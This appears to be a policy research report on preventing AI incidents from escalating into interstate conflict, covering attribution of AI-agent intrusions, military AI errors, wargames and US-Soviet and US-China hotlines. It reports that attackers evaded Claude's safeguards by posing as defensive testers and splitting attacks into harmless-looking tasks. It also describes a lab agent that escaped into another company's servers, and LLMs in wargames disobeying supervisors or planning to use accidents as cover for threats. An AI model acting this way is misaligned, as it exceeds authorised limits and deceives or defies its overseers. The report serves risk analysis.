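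Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that existing methods of attribution still work but are becoming harder to apply, partly because agents can generate false signals. Investigators would like to know early whether they are dealing with an agent. As of February 2026, the US government had no systematic way to tell whether a cyber attack had relied on new AI capabilities, according to Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026). Some intruders can be recognized as agents, for instance because they act faster than any person could, but that doesn't show who runs them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face suspected it was dealing with an agent days before it learned whose it was.

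### The campaign that Anthropic attributed to China

The best-documented case of a state using an AI agent shows how much attribution can still depend on human behaviour. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

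Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from a US think tank, adds that the group built its own software to guide Claude through the stages of an attack and around the model's safeguards.

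Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report does not explain how it reached that conclusion. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The attackers' servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said the company had further evidence that it could not disclose.

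Office hours are a clue to who carried out an attack only because people had to choose targets and approve each stage. An unsupervised agent's activity would not follow office hours. It might instead follow the schedule of the laboratory staff who start and stop its tests. Investigators would then identify the right country but could mistake a company for a government department.

Outside experts could not check Anthropic's conclusion. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, notes that the report contained no technical indicators, the traces that other organisations need to tell whether the same intruder has attacked them. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the report gave no hint about attribution. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately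 with technology firms and research laboratories. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, was concerned that outsiders did not know how much AI had really sped up the work.

Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, found the choice of model odd, because a Chinese state group that wanted to stay hidden could have used a private model that no American company was watching. Saade suggested that the group may have wanted Washington to notice. That is speculation, and the group might have picked Claude because it worked well. These critics do not propose another culprit, and Anthropic may well be right. But a government accused on this public evidence could deny everything, and a third country would have no way to tell whether the accusation was true.

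### How stray agents change the odds

The risk of blaming a state wrongly depends on the quality of the evidence and on how common stray agents are. Suppose investigators have narrowed an intrusion down to two explanations, a rival state or a stray agent, and find traces that are twice as likely if a state did it. For instance, 60% of state intrusions leave such traces and 30% of stray-agent intrusions do. Out of 1,000 intrusions:

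- If stray agents cause 1% of them, there are 10 accidents and 990 state operations. The traces appear in 3 of the accidents and 594 of the state operations. A government that blames a state whenever it finds them is wrong in 3 cases out of 597, or about 0.5%.
- If stray agents cause 20% of them, there are 200 accidents and 800 state operations. The traces appear in 60 and 480 of these, so the government is wrong in 60 cases out of 540, or about 11%.

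If stray agents cause a share *s* of intrusions, the chance of error is *s* / (*s* + 2(1 − *s*)). As that share rises from 1% to 20%, the error rate rises from about one in 200 to one in nine, even though the evidence is equally strong. Analysts who rely on their past record would not notice the change until they had made several mistakes.

The shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real share. It may fall during a crisis if the rival hacks more while laboratories keep testing agents at the usual rate. However, the calculation leaves out criminals and third states, which would raise the chance of blaming the wrong government. It also assumes that the traces stay as informative as before. If stray agents began using the same tools and routes as state hackers, the evidence would no longer favour either explanation, and the error in the 20% case would rise to 20%.

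Assuming an accident would usually be wrong too. Even when stray agents cause a fifth of intrusions, a state is responsible in eight out of nine cases where the traces appear. B needs better evidence before it can safely believe either explanation. To bring the chance of wrongly blaming a state back down to 0.5% at that rate, the evidence would have to be about 50 times as likely to appear if a state were responsible as if a stray agent were.

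### Could developers' records make attribution easier?

Strong evidence may also exist outside the victim's network. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record which account used it, what the user asked for, and what the model did at each step. Investigators of ordinary hacking rarely see the attacker's instructions, but an agent's records may show whether someone ordered it to break into a hospital or it did so while working on another task. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* argues that Anthropic could discover and stop the 2025 campaign only because the hackers used a proprietary model whose activity the company could see. If that is right, investigators could have better evidence about agents than they had about human hackers, at least while attackers depend on a few large providers. Lin notes that even a careful attacker cannot be certain of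 staying hidden.

The advantage is smaller with open-weight models, because an attacker can run one on private machines and keep no records or delete them. Even a provider's records may lead only to an account in a false name. Records are likely to help more with accidents than with attacks, since a laboratory testing its own agent normally keeps them and has less reason than a spy to destroy them. OpenAI's staff used evidence in system logs to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to their own test, according to *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, an analysis by the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

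But the laboratory first has to check its records, and in 2026 some developers did not read their records of intrusions for months. In the hospital example, the records are also in A, where B's investigators cannot demand them. B has to persuade A's government to find the right laboratory while B still suspects that government of the attack.

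## Could an error by a military AI system start or worsen a conflict?

When a warship or a missile battery fires, the victim can usually tell whose weapon it was, so attribution is much less of a problem than after a computer intrusion. But the victim still does not know whether anyone meant to fire. Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases (initiation, action, effect and response), which help to show how an error could lead to a fight and where a message could still stop it.

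### From a wrong label to a reply

Suppose that during the standoff at the reef, a patrol aircraft from B flies towards one of A's destroyers, and the destroyer's defence system labels the aircraft an incoming missile.

| What happens | Phase | What could a message do? |
|---|---|---|
| The system mislabels the aircraft | Initiation | Nothing, unless B announced the flight beforehand |
| An officer on the destroyer accepts the label | Initiation | Nothing, because the officer has only seconds |
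| The destroyer fires | Action | Nothing |
| The aircraft goes down, and B looks for a reason | Effect | A can tell B that the shot was an error and that it is preventing another |
| B decides how to reply | Response | A's message can still prevent a reply if B believes it in time |
| Automated systems on both sides fire at each other | Response | It comes too late for the first exchange but may stop the next |

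After the aircraft is lost, how long A has to explain before B responds depends partly on how vulnerable B feels. If B's admirals believe they could lose their own ships by waiting ten minutes, they may not wait for an explanation.

A may also struggle to explain the failure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI models fail in unpredictable ways that are hard to explain simply or fix reliably. B will want to know whether the same system could fire again in an hour. A can answer convincingly by switching the system off, but that would leave its destroyer less protected during the standoff.

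A system that works as designed can start a crisis too. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes a scenario from Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle management system then assigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That choice is efficient, but China might have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether it is under nuclear attack.

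Some governments may want their rivals to think that a weapon will fire without orders. Keating describes a scenario by Michael Horowitz in which President Kennedy blockades Cuba in 1962 with a system programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to pass. This threat might deter the Soviet Union. But if the system fired by mistake, Soviet leaders could accept that nobody had ordered the shot and still blame the United States for programming the system to fire without orders.

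The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests an automatic pause for exchanges that move too fast for governments to message each other. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. Under a treaty, they would build into their AI systems a mechanism that scaled back attacks when the metric rose too fast, while surveillance continued. The Center concedes that an aggressor might reach its objectives without triggering the mechanism. Each side would also need to know that the other had not disabled it. Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, points out in a reply to Sisson that outsiders can hardly tell which drones or satellites contain AI software.

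### When operators believed the machine and when they did not

In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles, one after the other. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was responsible for notifying the leadership of such launches. Without any message from Washington, he instead declared a false alarm, relying partly on intuition and partly on the thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. According to Fujimoto and Benz, sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warnings.

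During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence crews trusted their system too much. In March, a Patriot's computer classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and received no friend-or-foe signal from the aircraft. They fired, killing both men on board. In April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had taken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The people in charge did not stop either launch. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses US Army and Navy air defence incidents as one of its case studies of how over-reliance leads knowledgeable people into serious errors.

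The Patriot's victims were allies, so nobody mistook the shots for an attack on Britain or the US Navy. The same error against a Russian aircraft would have been far more dangerous.

A crew can also cause a disaster by rejecting a system's correct output. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Iran did not accept the American explanation that the shooting was an error.

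All of these systems predate modern machine learning. An AI model may fail in less familiar ways, but its operator faces much the same problem of deciding whether to believe it. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents promised that a human would approve any use of nuclear weapons, but such approval helps only if that person knows when to doubt the machine.

### Can training correct the operator?

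Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is unjustified distrust of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues describe two forms of automation bias. A person may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or may act on a wrong alert, as the Patriot crews did.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 ordinary citizens, all adults, in nine countries. They judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary's, then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an algorithm, with high or low confidence, or no suggestion at all. The experiment measured how much the advice changed each person's answer.

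Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 took part. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than a comparison group of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This result was not obvious in advance, because officers who expect fast battles might be more willing to let a machine make decisions.

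This result is encouraging, but the cadets were students answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. They also all attended an American academy that teaches the use of AI, while the comparison group came from nine countries, so the experiment cannot prove that training made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A survey also cannot reproduce the pressure on the Patriot crew, who had one minute to decide.

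A more accurate system will make fewer mistakes, but its operators may be less likely to catch them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. There may also be fewer operators. With Maven, an American targeting system, 20 people achieved results comparable to those of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war.

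### Experts in a Taiwan crisis

Wargames with human players can also examine what governments would decide after an accident. Between August 2023 and November 2024, researchers at the Hoover Institution ran a game about an AI weapon in a crisis over Taiwan (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, archive record). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) analyses the choices of 214 players with government, military, intelligence or academic backgrounds, in 48 teams.

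Each team advised the US president. In the first move, an American carrier group faced a large number of small Chinese militia vessels, and the team set rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers varied what they told teams about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Before the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of what the team had recommended. It misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The team then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

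China's posture had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, but accuracy and training did not. The game had only about 12 teams for each combination of accuracy and training, so it could have missed a modest effect of either. Still, the result suggests that leaders pay close attention to what the other side does after an accident, which a crisis protocol can influence.

Teams that had acted aggressively in the first move were also more likely to choose aggressive options after the misfire (94%) than teams that had first chosen de-escalation (65%). A protocol might therefore work better if the two sides start using it before their positions harden.

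The players in this version were on the side whose weapon had misfired, and the organisers told them that it had not performed as intended. So the game could not test whether the victims would have believed that the weapon had misfired.

In autumn 2025 Keating played a version from the Chinese side, with a group of political staffers and China specialists. Their AI system could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region and had reached 95% accuracy in tests. They turned it on but required a human order before it fired. It malfunctioned anyway and killed American servicemen. The organisers had written the malfunction into the game, so the game is not evidence of how likely a malfunction is. But all the groups kept the requirement for a human order, however dangerous the crisis became.

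A system that is 95% accurate can also produce mostly false warnings if few contacts are hostile. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 contacts are hostile, and the system is right about 95% of the hostile contacts and 95% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 or 10 of the hostile contacts and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six warnings would be false.

Other games give no simple answer on whether AI makes a crisis worse. In *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024), a human committee and GPT-4 managed the same crisis, in which Chinese forces prevent American ships from helping a disabled destroyer near Taiwan. According to NSI's summary, the humans kept escalating, while GPT-4 played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that the balance of AI capabilities between two nuclear powers is unlikely to change how much escalation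 risk they perceive. It predicts that AI will instead change their choice of targets, since each side would try to disable the other's battle networks. This is dangerous because a state that suddenly loses sight of its rival may assume that a nuclear attack is coming.

### Language models in command

Researchers have also let language models play the governments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models that are now long out of date. Each model controlled eight nations through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models were prone to sudden escalation, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. They also describe a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, in which simulated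 agents sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

In a more recent experiment that included accidents, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 matches. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, in which the simulation replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps more violent. The simulation reported the accident to the model whose action it had replaced, but showed the opponent only the resulting action.

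Accidents occurred in 86% of the tournament's matches. That figure mostly reflects the rules, because small chances add up over a long match. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of an accident, the probability of at least one accident in ten such actions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents that raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale.

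The models' reasoning about accidents is more useful for designing a protocol. In some matches, they planned to exploit their own accidents. One model reasoned that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. Another reasoned that the accident could serve as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A human government could face the same temptation. If state B backs away after state A's accidental shot, A gives up an advantage by admitting the accident. A protocol that relies on honest admissions has to account for this incentive to hide accidents.

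Time pressure also appeared to matter. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation rose from 175 in open-ended matches to 900 in matches with a deadline, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the other details.

In Payne's best-known result, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of matches. But the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the difference in violence, and a side could win the match by gaining enough territory. Both sides also moved at the same time, so neither could wait for an explanation before responding.

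League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result from Payne's when they let models set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The two simulated states avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that state to settle a border dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and do not know whether the free choice of aims or of moves explains the difference. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing of models to decisions about proliferation and arms control.

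### How far do the games carry over to governments?

Wargamers cannot check their results against real nuclear wars, because there have been none between nuclear powers. There is also too little data on real AI failures in armed forces to estimate how often they would cause a crisis, as Sun Chenghao notes in another reply to Sisson. The percentages from these games should therefore not be read as forecasts.

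League and Dawson note that games give human players a strong bias towards action. Real leaders in a crisis can do nothing for a day, and may prefer to. They also have far more to lose. Former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers have played a nuclear crisis game that Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed in 2018, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Their experience makes their choices more informed, but they still don't face the danger of a real crisis.

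Language models are weaker stand-ins. When Lamparth and colleagues had three models play the Taiwan game, describing the simulated players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. Newer models may do better, but running any one of them a thousand times only gives a more precise measure of that model's behaviour. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly finds that abstract contests between models offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate.

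Model simulations matter more as a warning about AI advice than about AI acting on its own. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that neither democratic nor authoritarian leaders are likely to hand nuclear decisions to a machine. However, officers already consult models. Keating mentions that the top American general in South Korea told reporters he regularly uses ChatGPT to help with command decisions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise argues that the main danger is people relying too much on AI, not autonomy itself.

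Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear-armed states to be less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways if they are confident their forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. A state without that confidence has more reason to automate its response and less time to wait for a rival's explanation.

The games are most useful for identifying mechanisms that a protocol should guard against, such as a government benefiting from its own accident. Real accidents are better evidence of whether leaders can hold back. The mistaken American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 caused a diplomatic crisis but no fighting, and Pakistan did not fire back after India accidentally launched a missile into its territory in 2022. Keating notes that US-China relations were comparatively friendly in 1999 and that China's armed forces were much smaller.

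### Cyber attacks have rarely led to armed retaliation

The record is more reassuring for computer intrusions. The United States suspected Iraq of the Solar Sunrise intrusions but did not strike it. The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics led to public blame and criminal charges. The best-known exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. Governments sometimes use cyber operations to avoid a larger fight. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

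This history weighs against the assumption that B would answer the hospital intrusion with missiles. However, states may have shown restraint partly because most cyber attacks achieved little. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber attacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects because attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, had to work within complex secrecy rules, and had too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to ease the shortage of experts more than the other two constraints, which would make much more damaging attacks possible.

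Human attackers could also choose targets and limit the damage to avoid provoking an armed response. A stray agent makes no such calculation and might disable a hospital, or a radar network that B relies on for warning of an attack. If B lost its radar during the standoff, its commanders would have to decide whether A was about to strike, and the peaceful outcome of earlier intrusions would be little help.

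## Have hotlines and military incident agreements worked between rivals?

If B's radar failed during the standoff, A might have only minutes to reach B's commanders and convince them that no attack was coming. Rival governments have set up hotlines for such emergencies since 1963. Washington and Moscow have kept theirs open even when relations were very poor, but China has often left American calls unanswered. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it reportedly did not use the hotline between the two countries.

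### What Washington and Moscow agreed

According to Steven Miller's history for the Stanley Center (2020), proposals for a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders go back to at least 1958 but stalled until the Cuban missile crisis made the need seem urgent. Eight months after the crisis, the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963).

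The memorandum requires each government to keep the link working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The original link was a telegraph, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators could switch to a radio circuit if the cable failed. The memorandum reserves the link for "time of emergency" but lists no events that oblige a government to use it.

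A 1971 agreement, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, supplied such a list for nuclear weapons. The text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, sets these duties:

- Each side must immediately notify the other of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must at once try to render it harmless or destroy it without causing damage (Article 2).
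- Each side must also notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems, when this could create a risk of nuclear war (Article 3).
- Each side must announce planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction (Article 4).
- In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must act so as to make misinterpretation less likely, and may ask the other for information (Article 5).

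Article 2 covers "unexplained" incidents, so a government has to send its warning before it knows the cause. Article 3 may already apply to some AI incidents. If a stray AI agent got into an American or Russian missile warning network, the intrusion would plausibly count as interference, and the government that found it would have to warn the other. The United States and China have no equivalent agreement.

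The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement mostly regulates behaviour. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships had bumped each other, and ships and aircraft on both sides had made threatening moves. According to a Federation of American Scientists summary, the agreement requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and keep a safe distance when watching each other. They may not simulate attacks or shine lights on the other side's bridges. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area* (2016) also lists a requirement to use recognised signals, such as when ships are about to launch aircraft. A captain can therefore warn a nearby ship directly, without going through either capital.

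After an incident, the two navies exchange information through their attachés, and they meet every year to review the agreement. The first review, in 1973, led to a ban on simulated attacks against nonmilitary ships. Negotiating the agreement took only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the talks being practical and held between naval staffs, away from political attention.

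US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner originally wanted the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987 to watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and help manage them. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that the Soviet delegation insisted on a narrower role. The centres mainly exchange notices that other agreements require, in formats both sides have settled beforehand. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* explains that they are not meant to manage crises. Their representatives meet at least once a year.

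Under the 1987 text, each government decides how to staff its centre. The United States chose to staff its centre 24 hours a day, all year, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Operators test the line to Moscow every two hours. The American centre has two back-up sites and reaches Moscow by both satellite and undersea cable, Time reports.

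### Did these links make war less likely?

Governments keep most crisis messages secret, as Ruhl points out, and nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without a hotline. The public record may make hotlines look less useful or more useful than they were. Officials complain openly when a rival ignores their call, while a call that calms a dispute may stay secret for decades. But officials who built or ran a link also have reasons to praise it. Governments on better terms are more likely both to set up a link and to settle their disputes peacefully, even if the link contributes nothing.

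The two superpowers first used the 1963 link during the Six-Day War in 1967, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. Caspar Weinberger, then US defence secretary, called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. Russia Matters also reports that President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against hacking the US election. Obama's warning shows that leaders can use an old link for a new subject, but warning a suspected attacker is very different from admitting an accident.

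Naval incidents appear to have become less common after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Friendlier relations cannot fully explain the drop, because US-Soviet relations had been poor since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. However, Lehman's remark is not a count of incidents, and captains may have become more careful after earlier collisions even without the agreement.

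The best-documented crisis message went through the risk reduction centres, although crisis messages were not their official role. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centres to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The 1987 agreement allows such extra messages as a sign of goodwill, and the centres' staff and equipment were ready because they handled notices every day. Russia might have understood the alert without the message, since Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush that day and offer help.

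In 1995, Norwegian scientists notified Russia's foreign ministry before launching a weather research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons that are still unknown. When the early warning system detected the rocket, President Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. For several minutes, he and his top commanders considered whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" used to order a launch. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it through Russia's risk reduction centre, which is in the defence ministry. That is plausible, but nobody can be sure without knowing where the notice got lost.

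The link between the centres has also kept working when relations were very bad. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States sent 1,182 notices and received 891 under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, about as many as in earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but the two sides kept testing the line and committed to continue announcing missile launches. After New START expired in February 2026, Russian officials repeated their commitment to launch notices and crisis communication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

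The traffic was heavy because treaties required it. The American centre exchanged 12,892 messages under New START between 2017 and 2022, according to the yearly figures it gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov, but only 26 cybersecurity notifications in the same period. Adding a subject to a heavily used channel evidently does not ensure that governments will send messages about it.

### Which American calls did China answer?

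In January 1998, the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up talks on safety at sea. They announced a telephone line between their presidents that April and agreed on the Defense Telephone Link, for military leaders, in February 2008.

Calls on the U.S.-China defence link must be arranged in advance, and accounts of the delay differ. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a call requires 48 hours' notice. Geographical, citing the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that China has 48 hours to respond to a request. The first response may only be a question, such as what level of official the Americans expect to talk to. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes the slowest process, with a 48-hour window at each stage. If China used the whole window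 for the initial notification, the agreement to talk and the scheduling, six days would pass before anyone spoke. By contrast, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours.

Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, give the fullest public record of attempts to communicate during a crisis:

| Year | Situation | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US forces bomb China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
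| 2001 | A US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador calls China's foreign ministry | No answer for 12 hours |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | US radio messages ask for it back | The Chinese ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley calls his Chinese counterpart on the defence link | The counterpart takes the call |
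| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try to reach their counterparts | No contact |
| 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin requests a call on the defence link | Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declines |

Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered during the 2001 incident, while Freeman and McFarland mention only the ambassador's call.

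The 1999 case is the closest to the hospital example. The United States had done harm by mistake and wanted to talk, but the injured government was unwilling to listen. In 2023 the silence came from China, which owned the stray balloon. American diplomats asked about it while it was still drifting over the United States, and at first got no reply. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that Beijing then shared information slowly because it did not think the balloon was a big issue. A government whose AI agent had entered a foreign network could easily make the same mistake, because it may consider the incident a minor technical fault while the victim treats it as an intrusion.

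The successful call in 2020 came before any harm was done and addressed a fear that the Chinese military already had. American officials knew of that fear partly through unofficial contacts between the two countries. Milley reportedly promised to call ahead if the United States was going to attack. Warnings about AI incidents will often come after the damage is done, when the injured side is angry.

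Six public cases are too few to estimate how often China answers, and some successful uses may have been kept secret. But the pattern is consistent enough that Freeman and McFarland advise Washington not to rely on these links during a crisis. China has usually been more willing to negotiate new links after a crisis. For example, the talks that produced the 1998 presidential line followed the 1996 confrontation over Taiwan.

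The maritime talks are a more encouraging precedent. Godek and Elmgren conclude in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can sustain dialogues on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. This supports holding talks between crises, but they may not continue during one, because China often suspends routine military contacts at such times.

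### India's stray missile

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which came down in Pakistan, damaging some homes but killing nobody. People who spoke to BNN Bloomberg (2022) said Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong.

India first acknowledged the launch publicly on 11 March. The defence ministry's statement, quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022), blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan's military had held a press conference about the missile the night before.

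The two countries disagree about whether India had privately told Pakistan anything by then. An unnamed Indian source claimed that it had, but would not say when or at what level. Pakistani officials said they had received no information through the military hotline or any other channel, according to the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank. Bloomberg's sources also said that India had not used the hotline, which connects the two countries' top army commanders.

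The reason is unclear from public accounts. One possible reason is that the missile belonged to the air force while the hotline connected the armies, so a warning would have had to pass between services. An agreement requires India and Pakistan to announce flight tests of ballistic missiles, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and nobody had planned to launch it. Individual officers may also have feared the consequences of reporting the mistake. An Indian inquiry later found that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and all three lost their positions (Kadidal, 2022).

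A prompt call could hardly have prevented the crash, because the BrahMos is supersonic and has a range of 300 to 500 kilometres, so it reaches its target within minutes (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). But a call could have explained the crash while Pakistan was deciding whether to fire back. As far as the public record shows, Pakistan held back because of its officers' judgement, without any message to help them. India's government later acknowledged in court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*).

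India's explanation also failed to convince everyone. The government first blamed a malfunction, then human error five months later. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation. In a Pakistani study, Atia Ali Kazmi concluded that the launch was most likely deliberate. After an AI incident, it would be safer to say at first that the cause is unknown than to name a cause and have to correct it later.

### Why would a government refuse a call?

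Some Chinese scholars say China refuses calls deliberately. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted in China Brief, writes that China refuses and delays calls to show resolve and put pressure on the other side. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, complained to the US Senate in 2023 that China opened and shut channels to express pleasure or displeasure. That year China's defence ministry justified Wei's refusal by saying that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

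Chinese leaders also worry that a good hotline would make the United States more reckless. Freeman and McFarland compare this to the idea that seatbelts encourage speeding. If American commanders know that a call can ease tensions after a collision, they may send more surveillance flights close to China's coast. A reliable way to excuse accidents could raise a similar worry about governments that use AI agents for hacking, since it would make such operations less risky. The worry is weaker for the laboratory in the hospital case, which gains nothing from its agent's escape and may face lawsuits and new regulation at home.

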